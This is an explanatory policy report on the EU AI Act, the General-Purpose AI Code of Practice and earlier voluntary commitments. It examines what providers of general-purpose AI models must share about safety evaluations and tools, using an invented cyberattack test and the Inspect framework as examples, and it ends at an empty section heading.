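# Obligations of general-purpose AI providers to share safety evaluations and tools

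## Safety evaluations, who receives them, and what the AI Act says

Safety evaluations test what an AI model can do, tends to do or causes, and developers use them to judge how dangerous the model is. The most demanding ones concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and which companies can build into many products. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, has required providers of the most capable of these models to run such evaluations since 2 August 2025. Providers are companies or bodies that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market. How much of a test a provider has to share depends on which part is at issue and who would receive it.

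### The parts of an evaluation

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual kinds of evaluation, including question-and-answer sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model to make it misbehave) and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the expert groups behind the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a set of commitments that providers may sign. The chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

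The following example of a cyberattack evaluation is invented, but its design is ordinary. Testers build a sealed-off copy of a small company's computer network and plant weaknesses in it. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch a particular file from a protected server, and a short program checks whether the file arrived. They do this with 40 networks, ten attempts on each, and set human security professionals the same tasks for comparison. Suppose the model gets the file at least once on 12 of the 40 networks.

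That score is the result and the easiest part to share, perhaps with transcripts of the attempts. The test data are the forty networks and their solutions. These lose value if they circulate, because a later model trained on the solutions would score well without being any better at hacking. Samwald and colleagues list keeping test data out of training as one sign of a sound evaluation. They mention that canary strings can help. These are unique snippets of text that testers put in their files so that developers can find and filter out those files.

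Evaluation tools consist of the software that runs the networks and relays the model's commands, the scoring program, and the task sets. A provider can release the software with a few sample tasks and withhold the rest.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full abilities so that a test does not understate them. In this example, it could mean giving the model better instructions, more time or extra software, or testing a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A less careful tester might get 4 out of 40 from the same model on the same networks. Both scores would be accurate reports of what happened, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell how hard the tester tried.

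It is harder to determine what counts as best practice, such as whether a serious test needs ten attempts or a hundred. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as best for assessing and reducing risks. Providers can hardly accept a method they don't know about, so this definition assumes that they share some information, whether or not a rule requires it. The Code also uses a higher standard, the state of the art, which refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice.

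### Four recipients

A provider could share any of these with a regulator, independent external evaluators, the public or other developers. The regulator for general-purpose models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or body that does not depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and whose conclusions the provider does not control.

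A provider can have a duty to share with one of the four recipients without having a duty to share with the others. The AI Office may learn a great deal from a full confidential account while the public learns nothing. A score on a company's website informs the public but does not let a rival developer rerun the test. External evaluators often bring their own tests and need the provider to give them access to the model, ideally including a version with few safeguards. Full publication would serve all four, but it also carries the greatest risk if the material turns out to be dangerous or commercially valuable.

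### Duties under the AI Act

The Act has a lower tier of duties for all providers of general-purpose models and a higher tier for providers of the most capable models. The lower tier is in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which carries the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation of the model, including its testing process and evaluation results, so that they can supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The article does not require them to send it unprompted.

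Providers must also give businesses that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This part of the article does not mention evaluation results. Providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and they must publish a summary of the content they used for training. That summary is the only document Article 53 requires them to make public.

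The higher tier covers models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model is also presumed to belong to this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. Its provider then has to notify the Commission.

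The Commission can also designate a model on grounds other than compute, after an overall assessment. *CHAPTER V*, an annotated copy of these articles by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces a recital listing factors that may count, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. A provider that disagrees can submit a reasoned request for the Commission to reassess the model.

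This boundary also limits the exemption for open-source models in Article 53(2). To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. The provider is then exempt from the requirements to prepare technical documentation and to give information to businesses that build on the model. The copyright policy and the public training summary remain compulsory.

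Providers of models with systemic risk cannot use the exemption, however open their release. Article 53 contains no explanation for this, but a plausible one is that open weights replace only some of the missing documentation. Anyone can download and study the model, but the weights do not include the results of the developer's own tests. Open release can also increase the danger, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Samwald and colleagues list release strategies and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the possible sources of systemic risk. Even if these providers could use the exemption, it lifts only two points of Article 53, so the higher tier of duties would still apply.

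Article 55 of the AI Act, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by documented adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The wording of the first duty matters most for evaluation tools, because Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to "perform" their evaluations using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

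Point (a) requires providers to "perform" evaluations. A provider can comply by using suitable tools privately, since the provision doesn't mention sharing or name a recipient. Where the legislators wanted information shared, they said so and specified who should receive it. Under point (c), for example, providers must "report" serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

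Article 55's duty to use standardised tools seems to assume that somebody has shared some, since a tool is hardly "standardised" while a single company holds the only copy. But the article doesn't specify who must share them, and a standards body, a government institute or a university could supply them just as well as the provider.

For evaluations, Articles 53 and 55 plainly require only that providers give their results to the regulator on request. The description of the testing process that Article 53 requires presumably also covers some elicitation and method, though the article leaves the detail to an annex.

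Most of what regulators receive stays with them, because Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can still exchange information and issue warnings among themselves, and can pass confidential material to regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* gives August 2026 as the article's starting date. That looks like a mistake, because KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German occupational safety and standards body, groups the article with the rules on general-purpose models, which started earlier. Article 78 does not stop a provider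 from publishing its own tests, since it restrains those who receive information in applying the Act.

### The legal standing of the Code

Articles 53 and 55 are short and may leave providers unsure what counts as a sufficient evaluation, so Article 56 has the AI Office encourage and facilitate codes of practice. A code should cover "at least" the obligations in the two articles, including measures for assessing and managing systemic risks, with key performance indicators (numerical targets) where appropriate. These required topics are a minimum and do not include sharing tools between providers. The December 2024 draft added a duty to share tools, which was later removed.

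The resulting Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. It also names xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter and so must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide models with systemic risk. Providers can use the transparency and copyright chapters to show that they comply with Article 53.

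Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on it until a harmonised European standard is published. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories also benefit from increased trust because they are open about the measures they take.

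But a provider that follows the Code gets less legal protection than one that follows a harmonised standard, which is presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Signatories get no such presumption, and under the Code's first objective, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could accept that a signatory had followed every measure and still find that it had breached Article 55.

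Companies that do not sign the Code still have the same duties under the Act and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. They are not bound by anything in the Code that goes further than the Act, so if a duty to share tools appeared only in the Code, it would bind only signatories. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's Safety and Security chapter may influence what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

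Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could extend the Code's reach by approving it and giving it "general validity within the Union". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, replaced that paragraph and removed the option, but did not change Articles 53, 55 and 78. (The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* prints the new paragraph and then the repealed one, which can mislead a quick reader.) Articles 53 and 55 therefore still refer to an "approved" code, though Article 56 no longer contains a procedure for approving one. Presumably the Commission's published assessment that a code is adequate now serves as approval. The Commission can still write common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate.

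### How strong is a commitment?

The Act uses "shall" to state a duty. The Code and the voluntary promises around it use a wider range of verbs, and similar sentences about sharing can commit a company to very different things. The table lists the wording from strongest to weakest.

| Wording | What the signatory takes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "will" | A specific act | Conducting state-of-the-art model evaluations |
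| "commit to" | A general undertaking, with the details in "will" sentences below it | Identifying the systemic risks of a model |
| "commit to striving" | An effort, whatever comes of it | None among the Code's final commitments |
| "are encouraged to" | Nothing; the drafters would welcome the act | Publishing model documentation |
| "may" | Nothing; the signatory has permission | Smaller companies giving less detail in their reports to the AI Office |
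| "recognise" | Agreement that something is true or useful | The advantages of sharing evaluation methods |

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists all twelve commitments from the Code's three chapters. In each one, signatories "commit to" doing something, not just to trying. The measures that detail the commitments include softer promises. For example, signatories "will use best efforts" to gather information for forecasting when their models will reach higher levels of risk, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept that promise. The example of encouragement comes from the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary of the Code.

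Where the Code says a company "will" do something "as appropriate", the company has some room for judgement, but less than it seems, because the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Under that definition, a company could not justify an omission by cost alone.

In Recital (e), signatories "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", with the sharing of evaluation methods and infrastructure as the example. A signatory that shares neither does not breach the recital, because recitals are introductory clauses that guide how a legal text is read and create no duties of their own. One recital calls for every commitment to be read in the light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and the AI Office could cite it against a signatory that followed the wording of a measure but defeated its purpose. However, a recital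 cannot add a duty that the measures lack.

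## Voluntary promises and the first shared tools, 2023 to November 2024

Developers began publicly promising to share safety information two years before the AI Act's duties applied to them. Governments negotiated or wrote most of these promises, and the EU Code later drew on them.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) gives the full text. The second commitment is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

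The paragraph under that heading contains one firm promise, in which the companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices. They only "recognize" the importance of information sharing, which the forum "can facilitate." A company could therefore keep its promise by joining a forum without sharing any information. The commitments don't mention sharing evaluation tools.

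The companies promised the public more, committing to publish a report on every significant new model within the commitments' scope and to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in it. Each report "should include" the safety evaluations conducted and the results of adversarial testing, although a company could leave out tests of dangerous capabilities that it thought irresponsible to disclose. These promises covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier of the day, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not apply to the models people were using in July 2023.

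The administration's fact sheet made the sharing promise sound stronger than it was in the full text, which commits the companies only to a forum where they could share information. The fact sheet, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, says the companies "commit to sharing information" about managing AI risks with one another and with outsiders such as governments and academics.

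*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, noted that the voluntary commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) added that they named no common tests or benchmarks. Outsiders would therefore have struggled to compare the companies' published results.

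Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), under which the forum can facilitate sharing only "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The reference to contracts could be a large loophole, because a company can write confidentiality terms into its own contracts. The scope also changed to cover generative models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. That made sense for companies whose models were well behind GPT-4, because the July wording might never have applied to them. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

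In both rounds, the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Neither text specifies whose regulations count, so it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act could end promises the companies made to an American president.

### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop and deploy the most capable models. Its founders said it would support safety research, identify best practices and set up secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks, drawing on how cybersecurity researchers disclose software flaws. They also planned to focus early on a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks.

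That plan was more specific about evaluations than anything in the White House text. A public library would have served outside evaluators and small developers as well as the founders. But the plan was a statement of intent in a launch announcement, with no deadline. The founders had already met the one firm requirement of the second White House commitment by creating the forum.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, so its members then included six of the seven original White House signatories. During 2024 the forum published short papers on good practice in safety evaluation. The papers describe methods in general terms, which can help a reader plan a test, but they don't include the software to run one. The members did not sign an agreement to exchange sensitive safety information until 2025.

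### The G7's code of conduct

Evaluation reports and shared tools first appear by name in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies whose meetings also include the EU, issued the code on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for developers. The fourth is to "work towards responsible information sharing", which includes sharing, "as appropriate", evaluation reports and information on security and safety risks and dangerous capabilities. Under the code, developers should also establish or join mechanisms to develop and adopt "shared standards, tools, mechanisms, and best practices".

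The intended recipients include other developers, because the action concerns sharing "among organizations developing advanced AI systems", as well as with industry, governments, civil society and academia. The G7 code's list of things to share went further than the White House commitments. But the code only advises developers to share, since its main verb is "should", and it qualifies the advice on tools with "where appropriate". Reporting "should safeguard intellectual property rights", a clause that a developer could invoke for almost any internal software. Under the eighth action, developers are only "encouraged" to share research and best practices on reducing risk.

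Some passages do use the word "commit". In one, organisations "commit to work in collaboration with relevant actors across sectors" to address risks. But the governments wrote the code, and no company signed it when it came out. The National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* reported that the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to it. On monitoring, the governments promised only to develop proposals. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting scheme in which developers voluntarily answer questions about their own practices.

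### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from more countries than the White House group. The signatories included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China, as well as xAI and most of the large American developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

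The Seoul commitments said less about sharing than the White House commitments had. In AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", and one of the practices listed is "to work toward information sharing". The list doesn't specify what they would share or with whom. The phrase closely follows the heading of the White House's second commitment but leaves out the forum, which was the only part of the earlier version that could be checked.

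Two other passages are stronger. In paragraph V the companies say they "will contribute to and take into account emerging best practice", along with international standards and the science of risk assessment. A company can hardly contribute to best practice while keeping all its methods secret, so this comes close to a duty to share something. The company could still choose what to contribute, and a single research paper might be enough.

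Under Paragraph VII, the companies will tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Where appropriate, the companies "should" still give the details they can't publish to trusted actors, including the government of the country where they have their headquarters. Among the first 16 signatories, only Mistral AI has its headquarters in the EU, and for most of the developers that the AI Office now supervises, the home government is that of the United States.

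The firmest promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company would handle severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had done so by looking at its website. The promise to share was vaguer and had no equivalent test. According to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers had agreed at the earlier Bletchley summit, in November 2023, to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. This is only indirect evidence about sharing tools and results, because the Bletchley promise concerned access to models, but it suggests that a voluntary promise can easily lapse even when a government is asking for what it was promised.

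Governments at the same summit were more specific about what their own institutions would share. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that AI safety institutes around the world would exchange best practice and evaluation data sets and work on compatible guidelines for safety testing.

### Inspect, a tool that anyone can use

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had released its own shared tool, Inspect, eleven days before the Seoul announcement. Inspect is a software framework for running evaluations, written in Python. Its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially.

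An evaluation in Inspect is a "task", which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input, such as a question or an instruction, and usually a target, which is the correct answer or the condition for success. The solver determines how the model tackles the input. It can simply send the question and collect one reply, or it can prompt the model to reason step by step, criticise its own answer and try again. The scorer compares the outcome with the target by matching text, running a check or asking another model to grade the answer.

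The invented cyberattack test from the previous section would fit this structure, with its 40 company networks as 40 samples. The solver would give the model a command line and run a loop. In each round, the model would propose a command, Inspect would execute it inside a sealed-off environment, and the output would go back to the model. The loop would continue until the model submitted an answer or reached a limit on time or length. The scorer would then check whether the protected file arrived. Inspect would run each sample ten times and log every message and command, so that someone else could later read how the model succeeded or failed.

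Testers need to share even how they calculate the final score. In the example, the model got the file at least once on 12 of the 40 networks, which is 30%. Suppose that on each of those 12 it succeeded in only two of the ten attempts. Then it succeeded in 24 of 400 attempts, or 6%. Both figures are correct, and Inspect can calculate either. If two developers reported "the success rate" without sharing their scoring code, their figures could differ by a factor of five even if their models were identical.

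Most of the elicitation goes into the solver. A careless solver might produce the less thorough tester's result of 4 out of 40, while a good one might produce the 12. A developer that shares its dataset and scorer but not its solver withholds much of what made the test informative. A developer can also publish the solver and scorer but keep the real networks secret, which is often safer.

The framework itself contains none of this sensitive material, which is presumably one reason a government could release it openly with little risk. It saves other testers from having to build the surrounding machinery. They can run the same task on models from different companies by changing the model's name in a command, and they can read each other's code because it is organized the same way.

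By 2026 Inspect had important users outside the British government. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, had moved its measurements to Inspect from a platform it had built. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than a hundred ready-made evaluations, many from outside contributors. The exact number of users is unknown because people can download the software without registering and companies may not disclose internal use.

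A public body paid for Inspect, though no rule required anyone to create it. This is some evidence that shared tools can exist without a law making developers hand over theirs. But a government institute can publish only what it has, and the company that trained a new model may well know best how to elicit its abilities.

### How codes of practice entered the AI Act

The EU's legislators took up the idea of a code of practice for general-purpose models only late in the legislative process. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for these models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament later proposed some, but neither proposed codes of practice. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council proposed extending the requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose ones. The Parliament wanted specific duties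 for "foundation models" in the law itself, and a regular dialogue in which the AI Office and providers would discuss best practices for self-governance.

Codes appeared only in the institutions' final negotiations, which left no public record. The idea apparently came from an informal paper by France, Germany and Italy in November 2023. The three governments objected to imposing "un-tested norms" on foundation models and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", along with compulsory model cards, short documents describing a model.

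The result was a compromise between binding duties and self-regulation. The legislators never had to decide whether developers should share their evaluation tools, because they left such questions to a drafting process in which the developers took part.

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office received 427 submissions to its first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The independent experts it had appointed to chair four working groups then had about six weeks to produce a draft.

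### The first draft of the Code

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November 2024. The chairs described it as light in detail and listed six principles to guide later versions, including "support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem". They explained that many measures aimed to help different groups cooperate, for example through "sharing general-purpose AI safety infrastructure and best practices amongst model providers". The principle therefore covered sharing with other developers, but it was guidance for the drafters and did not bind any company.

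According to a recital to the rules on systemic risk, many methods of assessing risk are expensive and take a lot of work, so signatories "encourage each other to 'share the load'". They could do this by exchanging evaluations, infrastructure and good practice, or by hiring qualified outside firms, perhaps with help from industry organisations. This encouragement came from fellow companies and created no duty to share.

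Sub-Measure 10.8, "Sharing tools & best practices", was the provision closest to a duty. Signatories would "strive to make" the best safety evaluations, tooling and accompanying practices "widely accessible to relevant actors in the AI ecosystem". They could limit sharing in "specifically identified cases" to protect commercially sensitive information, public security or the validity of future evaluations, or because of proliferation risks.

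No measure in the draft required a developer to share anything with another developer. Sub-Measure 10.8 only required signatories to try to share, and the term "relevant actors" left open who should benefit, although the drafting principle suggests that other providers were among them. A signatory that never tried to share would still have broken the provision. The exception also implied that signatories needed a reason each time they withheld something, so a company could not easily have justified a policy of keeping every tool private.

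Other parts of the draft could have spread methods indirectly. Signatories committed to publish a Safety and Security Report on each model with systemic risk, redacted where necessary. Each report had to contain enough scientific detail for others to assess the methods independently. A rival could have learned from it how a test worked, but would not have received the software, the task sets or, probably, the most sensitive parts of the elicitation. Sub-Measure 12.1 also listed safety tools "made available to other actors" as an optional way for signatories to reduce risk.

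The draft was firmer about the other recipients. It said signatories "will send" their reports to the AI Office before putting a model on the market, and must send the same version they used for their own decision. It also said they "will ensure" sufficient testing by independent experts before deployment, for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. Sub-Measure 10.9 required results to be transparent and easy to compare, with their uncertainties, whenever a signatory shared them with the AI Office or the public. This requirement did not cover results shared with other companies.

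The voluntary promises influenced parts of the draft. The chairs named the G7 code and the Seoul commitments among their sources, and the Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account. The draft's exception for commercial secrets in public reports repeated the Seoul wording almost exactly, including the test of whether disclosure would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The draft also used "strive" much as the White House and Seoul texts had used "work toward".

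The chairs seemed unsure about Sub-Measure 10.8. They asked which channels could allow sharing without putting "undue additional pressure" on the research teams at the forefront of AI safety, and whether start-ups and smaller companies would benefit most, since they might be able to use tools they could not afford to build. Sharing saves the recipient work, but someone at the company that built the tool has to clean up the code, document it and answer questions, and that person may be one of the few who can write new tests.

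Participants had two weeks, until 28 November, to respond. The AI Office's feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), let them rate Sub-Measure 10.8 anywhere from "close to where it needs to be" to "should be removed in its entirety". They could also propose a key performance indicator to add to the sub-measure, in up to 500 characters.

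## The duty to share tools in the December 2024 draft

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and published a second on 19 December 2024, five weeks after the first. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) expanded the two sentences on sharing to four paragraphs and set two numerical targets. The provision, now numbered Measure 10.8, kept its title, "Sharing tools & best practices".

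The measure was part of a commitment on collecting evidence about risk, which applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. In their note on changes to that commitment, the chairs didn't explain why they expanded the measure. But several additions address questions they had asked in November about which channels to use, how to protect safety researchers' time and whether smaller companies would benefit most.

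### What signatories would have shared

The measures in this draft use "commit to" where the first draft mostly used "will". A plain "commit to" is therefore a firm promise, while "commit to striving" is a promise only to make an effort. The table places each clause of Measure 10.8 on the scale of wording set out earlier.

| Subject of the clause | Wording | What the signatory takes on |
|---|---|---|
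| Making best practice widely accessible | "commit to making" | A result |
| Making evaluation tools available | "commit to also striving" | An effort |
| Sharing expertise with SMEs and newer providers | "commit to aiming" | An effort |
| Sharing some test data | "may" | Nothing |
| Protecting the capacity for safety research | "commit to ensuring" | A result |
| Adding staff to do the extra work | "will consider" | Thinking about it |
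| Sharing through industry organisations | "are encouraged to" | Nothing |
| Keeping those organisations open to competitors | "will ensure" | A result |

The December draft's firmest commitment to share covered best practices. In the first draft, signatories would only "strive" to share best practices, tools and evaluations. The chairs then treated best practices separately and removed "strive" from that commitment, perhaps because a written description of a method is easier to share than working software and reveals less.

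The December 2024 draft didn't define best practice, but it defined state-of-the-art evaluation methods as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, tendencies or effects. The comparison had to include methods that companies use internally as well as published ones. Like the final Code's definition of best practice, this definition would have worked only if companies shared a good deal of information.

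The promise was also broad enough for a company to share only the easy parts. It covered best practice in "evidence collection", which in the draft included literature reviews, incident data and monitoring after release. A signatory could have published good guidance on all of these while saying little about how it elicits dangerous abilities from its models.

Signatories would commit only to "striving" to make tools available "where appropriate". The first draft, in November, had described the recipients only as "relevant actors". The December draft named other model providers and third-party evaluators, which meant the chairs wanted companies to try to give evaluation tools to their direct competitors.

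The clause on expertise was meant to help SMEs and newer providers, and it applied especially to signatories that already had extensive in-house tooling and experience. "Aiming" to share is about as weak a commitment as "striving" to share. Still, expertise can be worth more to a newcomer than code. For example, an experienced tester knows how to tell whether a model failed a task because of a software bug or because the task was too hard.

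The second draft dealt with test data last, saying only that signatories "may" share it. This was weaker than the first draft, in which signatories were to strive to share the "safety evaluations" themselves. The chairs had made the duty firmer for methods, left it about the same for tools and nearly dropped it for the content of the tests.

### Grounds for holding back

Signatories would apply "additional caution" to two kinds of test data. The first was data with a high risk of proliferation, because a test set "could become a training set for a misuse actor". The 40 networks and their solutions in the invented cyberattack test would help anyone train a model to break into real networks. A set of expert questions and answers about making a pathogen would pose the same problem.

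The second was data whose release would spoil the test, because later models could train on it. The draft warned against "fully releasing currently active held-out test sets", which are tests that a company keeps private. Because the warning covered only the full release of tests still in use, a company could have published five of the networks as samples, or all 40 once it had retired the test.

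The draft allowed signatories to share test data but did not require it, so they did not have to justify withholding it. These two cautions therefore served mainly to discourage careless releases.

The other two grounds, public security and commercially sensitive information, mattered more because they applied to "the sharing of information" in general, so a signatory could also have used them to withhold best practice and tools. The first draft had allowed withholding only in "specifically identified cases". The second draft instead allowed it where the interest in secrecy would "outweigh the safety benefit", and let the signatory decide whether it did.

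The duty would have been hard to apply to elicitation methods, the instructions and extra software used to get the best results from a model on a test. Those used for a hacking test may be close to what the company sells as a coding assistant, so it has a commercial reason to keep them private. They can also be dangerous, and Measure 10.4 required signatories to protect riskier methods with stronger security. A company could have cited both reasons for withholding its elicitation methods, which outsiders would find the hardest part of the test to rebuild.

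Companies would have had to explain some decisions not to share. Under Measure 10.8, they would record their concerns about test data, "where appropriate", in the Model Report, the safety and security report that a signatory gives the AI Office for each model. This requirement comes before the sentence on public security and commercial information and doesn't seem to apply to those concerns. Measure 5.1 was broader, since it required every Model Report to document when considerations weighed against publicly sharing details of evaluations. It refers to a "Measure 9.8", which doesn't exist, and the chairs evidently meant 10.8. The AI Office could have questioned a weak explanation, but neither measure gave it the power to order a release.

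### Protecting safety research and competitors

The chairs added a rule that sharing must not reduce a signatory's capacity to do safety research. Signatories would "consider" hiring or assigning engineers and support staff to help with sharing, while keeping the workload of existing safety researchers the same.

This rule could have given companies an easy way to avoid sharing tools. A signatory had to ensure that its safety research did not suffer but only had to strive to share its tools, so the research would take priority if the two conflicted. A company could have considered hiring, decided against it, shared no tools and argued that it was following the measure. The chairs presumably intended companies to pay for the extra work, but they didn't require them to.

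The drafters hoped that the AI Office, or public bodies it designated, such as the international network of AI safety institutes, would organise the sharing. Until then, the draft encouraged signatories to use industry organisations, provided that these had no strict membership requirement or other restriction that would exclude potential competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers, was the obvious place for signatories to share tools, but sharing them only there would probably have broken the rule. A signatory could have complied by also offering the tools to outsiders. The draft gives no reason for the condition, but an exclusive group could let established companies split the cost of safety testing while each newcomer paid the full cost itself.

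### The two targets

The chairs attached two key performance indicators (KPIs) to the measure. The numbers in them vary by company because the AI Act requires KPIs to reflect differences in size and capacity.

| Target | Large companies | SMEs | Large companies that "substantially release open-source models" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPI 10.8.1: relevant parties who have received guidance on best practice | 10 | 0 | 10 |
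| KPI 10.8.2: new evaluation tools, each shared with at least 5 other providers or evaluators | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a target of zero, an SME that signed would have committed to making its best practices widely accessible, because the text of Measure 10.8 made no exception for small companies. But the AI Office would have had no number to hold the SME to.

Neither target specifies a period. Over three years, a large company that put four models on the market each year would have to share three tools if the target applied once, nine if it applied every year and 36 if it applied to every model. Most of the draft's other KPIs avoid this problem because they are percentages of the evaluations in a Model Report or come with a deadline or frequency.

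It is also unclear what makes a tool "new". The word could mean that nobody had built such a tool before, that the company had not shared it before, or that it had appeared since the last count. An updated version of an old tool might or might not qualify.

Neither KPI takes quality into account. A company could meet the second target with three short scripts, but would reach only a third of it by releasing one framework as useful as Inspect. Both KPIs therefore fall short of the chairs' own drafting principles, under which KPIs should be "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention".

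The draft also defined the recipients loosely. A company could have given all three tools to the same five evaluators, including firms it already paid to test its models, and counted those five again among the ten parties that received its guidance. It could then have met both targets with ten recipients in total and without publishing anything. But the measure required signatories to make best practice "widely accessible", so the first target was weaker than the requirement it was supposed to track.

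The measure was meant to help small and young companies, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, noted that these are the least likely to know whom to contact at a large developer. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he therefore suggested that large companies simply publish the information and then help smaller ones with whatever it did not cover, for instance through office hours or an email address for questions.

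Open publication would have been hard to count, however, because the developer of a public tool such as Inspect may not know who has it. Under a literal reading of the second target, a company could have received credit for emailing a tool to five chosen firms but not for putting the same tool online. The AI Office could have fixed this by treating open publication as enough to meet the target.

Brundage also complained that many of the draft's KPIs were much less demanding for SMEs and open-source providers, for no clear safety reason. His example was a target for exploratory safety research, set at 10% of research hours for large companies and zero for the others. A target of zero for SMEs is easier to defend when it applies to sharing tools, since they have fewer tools to share and the measure was partly for their benefit. It would also have made little difference, because few small companies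 can afford to train a model with systemic risk.

The zero for open-source providers is harder to justify. A large company that releases its models openly may have evaluation tools as good as anyone's, and releasing the weights does not give outsiders those tools. The chairs also did not explain how much a company had to release to count as "substantially" open-source, though they used the stricter word "exclusively" in another KPI.

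The targets for sharing do not look expensive. Brundage estimated that a large company already taking reasonable safety measures would need at most three more employees to comply with nearly all the provisions on systemic risk, including these targets. The only exceptions were two targets for the engineering time spent on elicitation.

### Provisions that supported the duty

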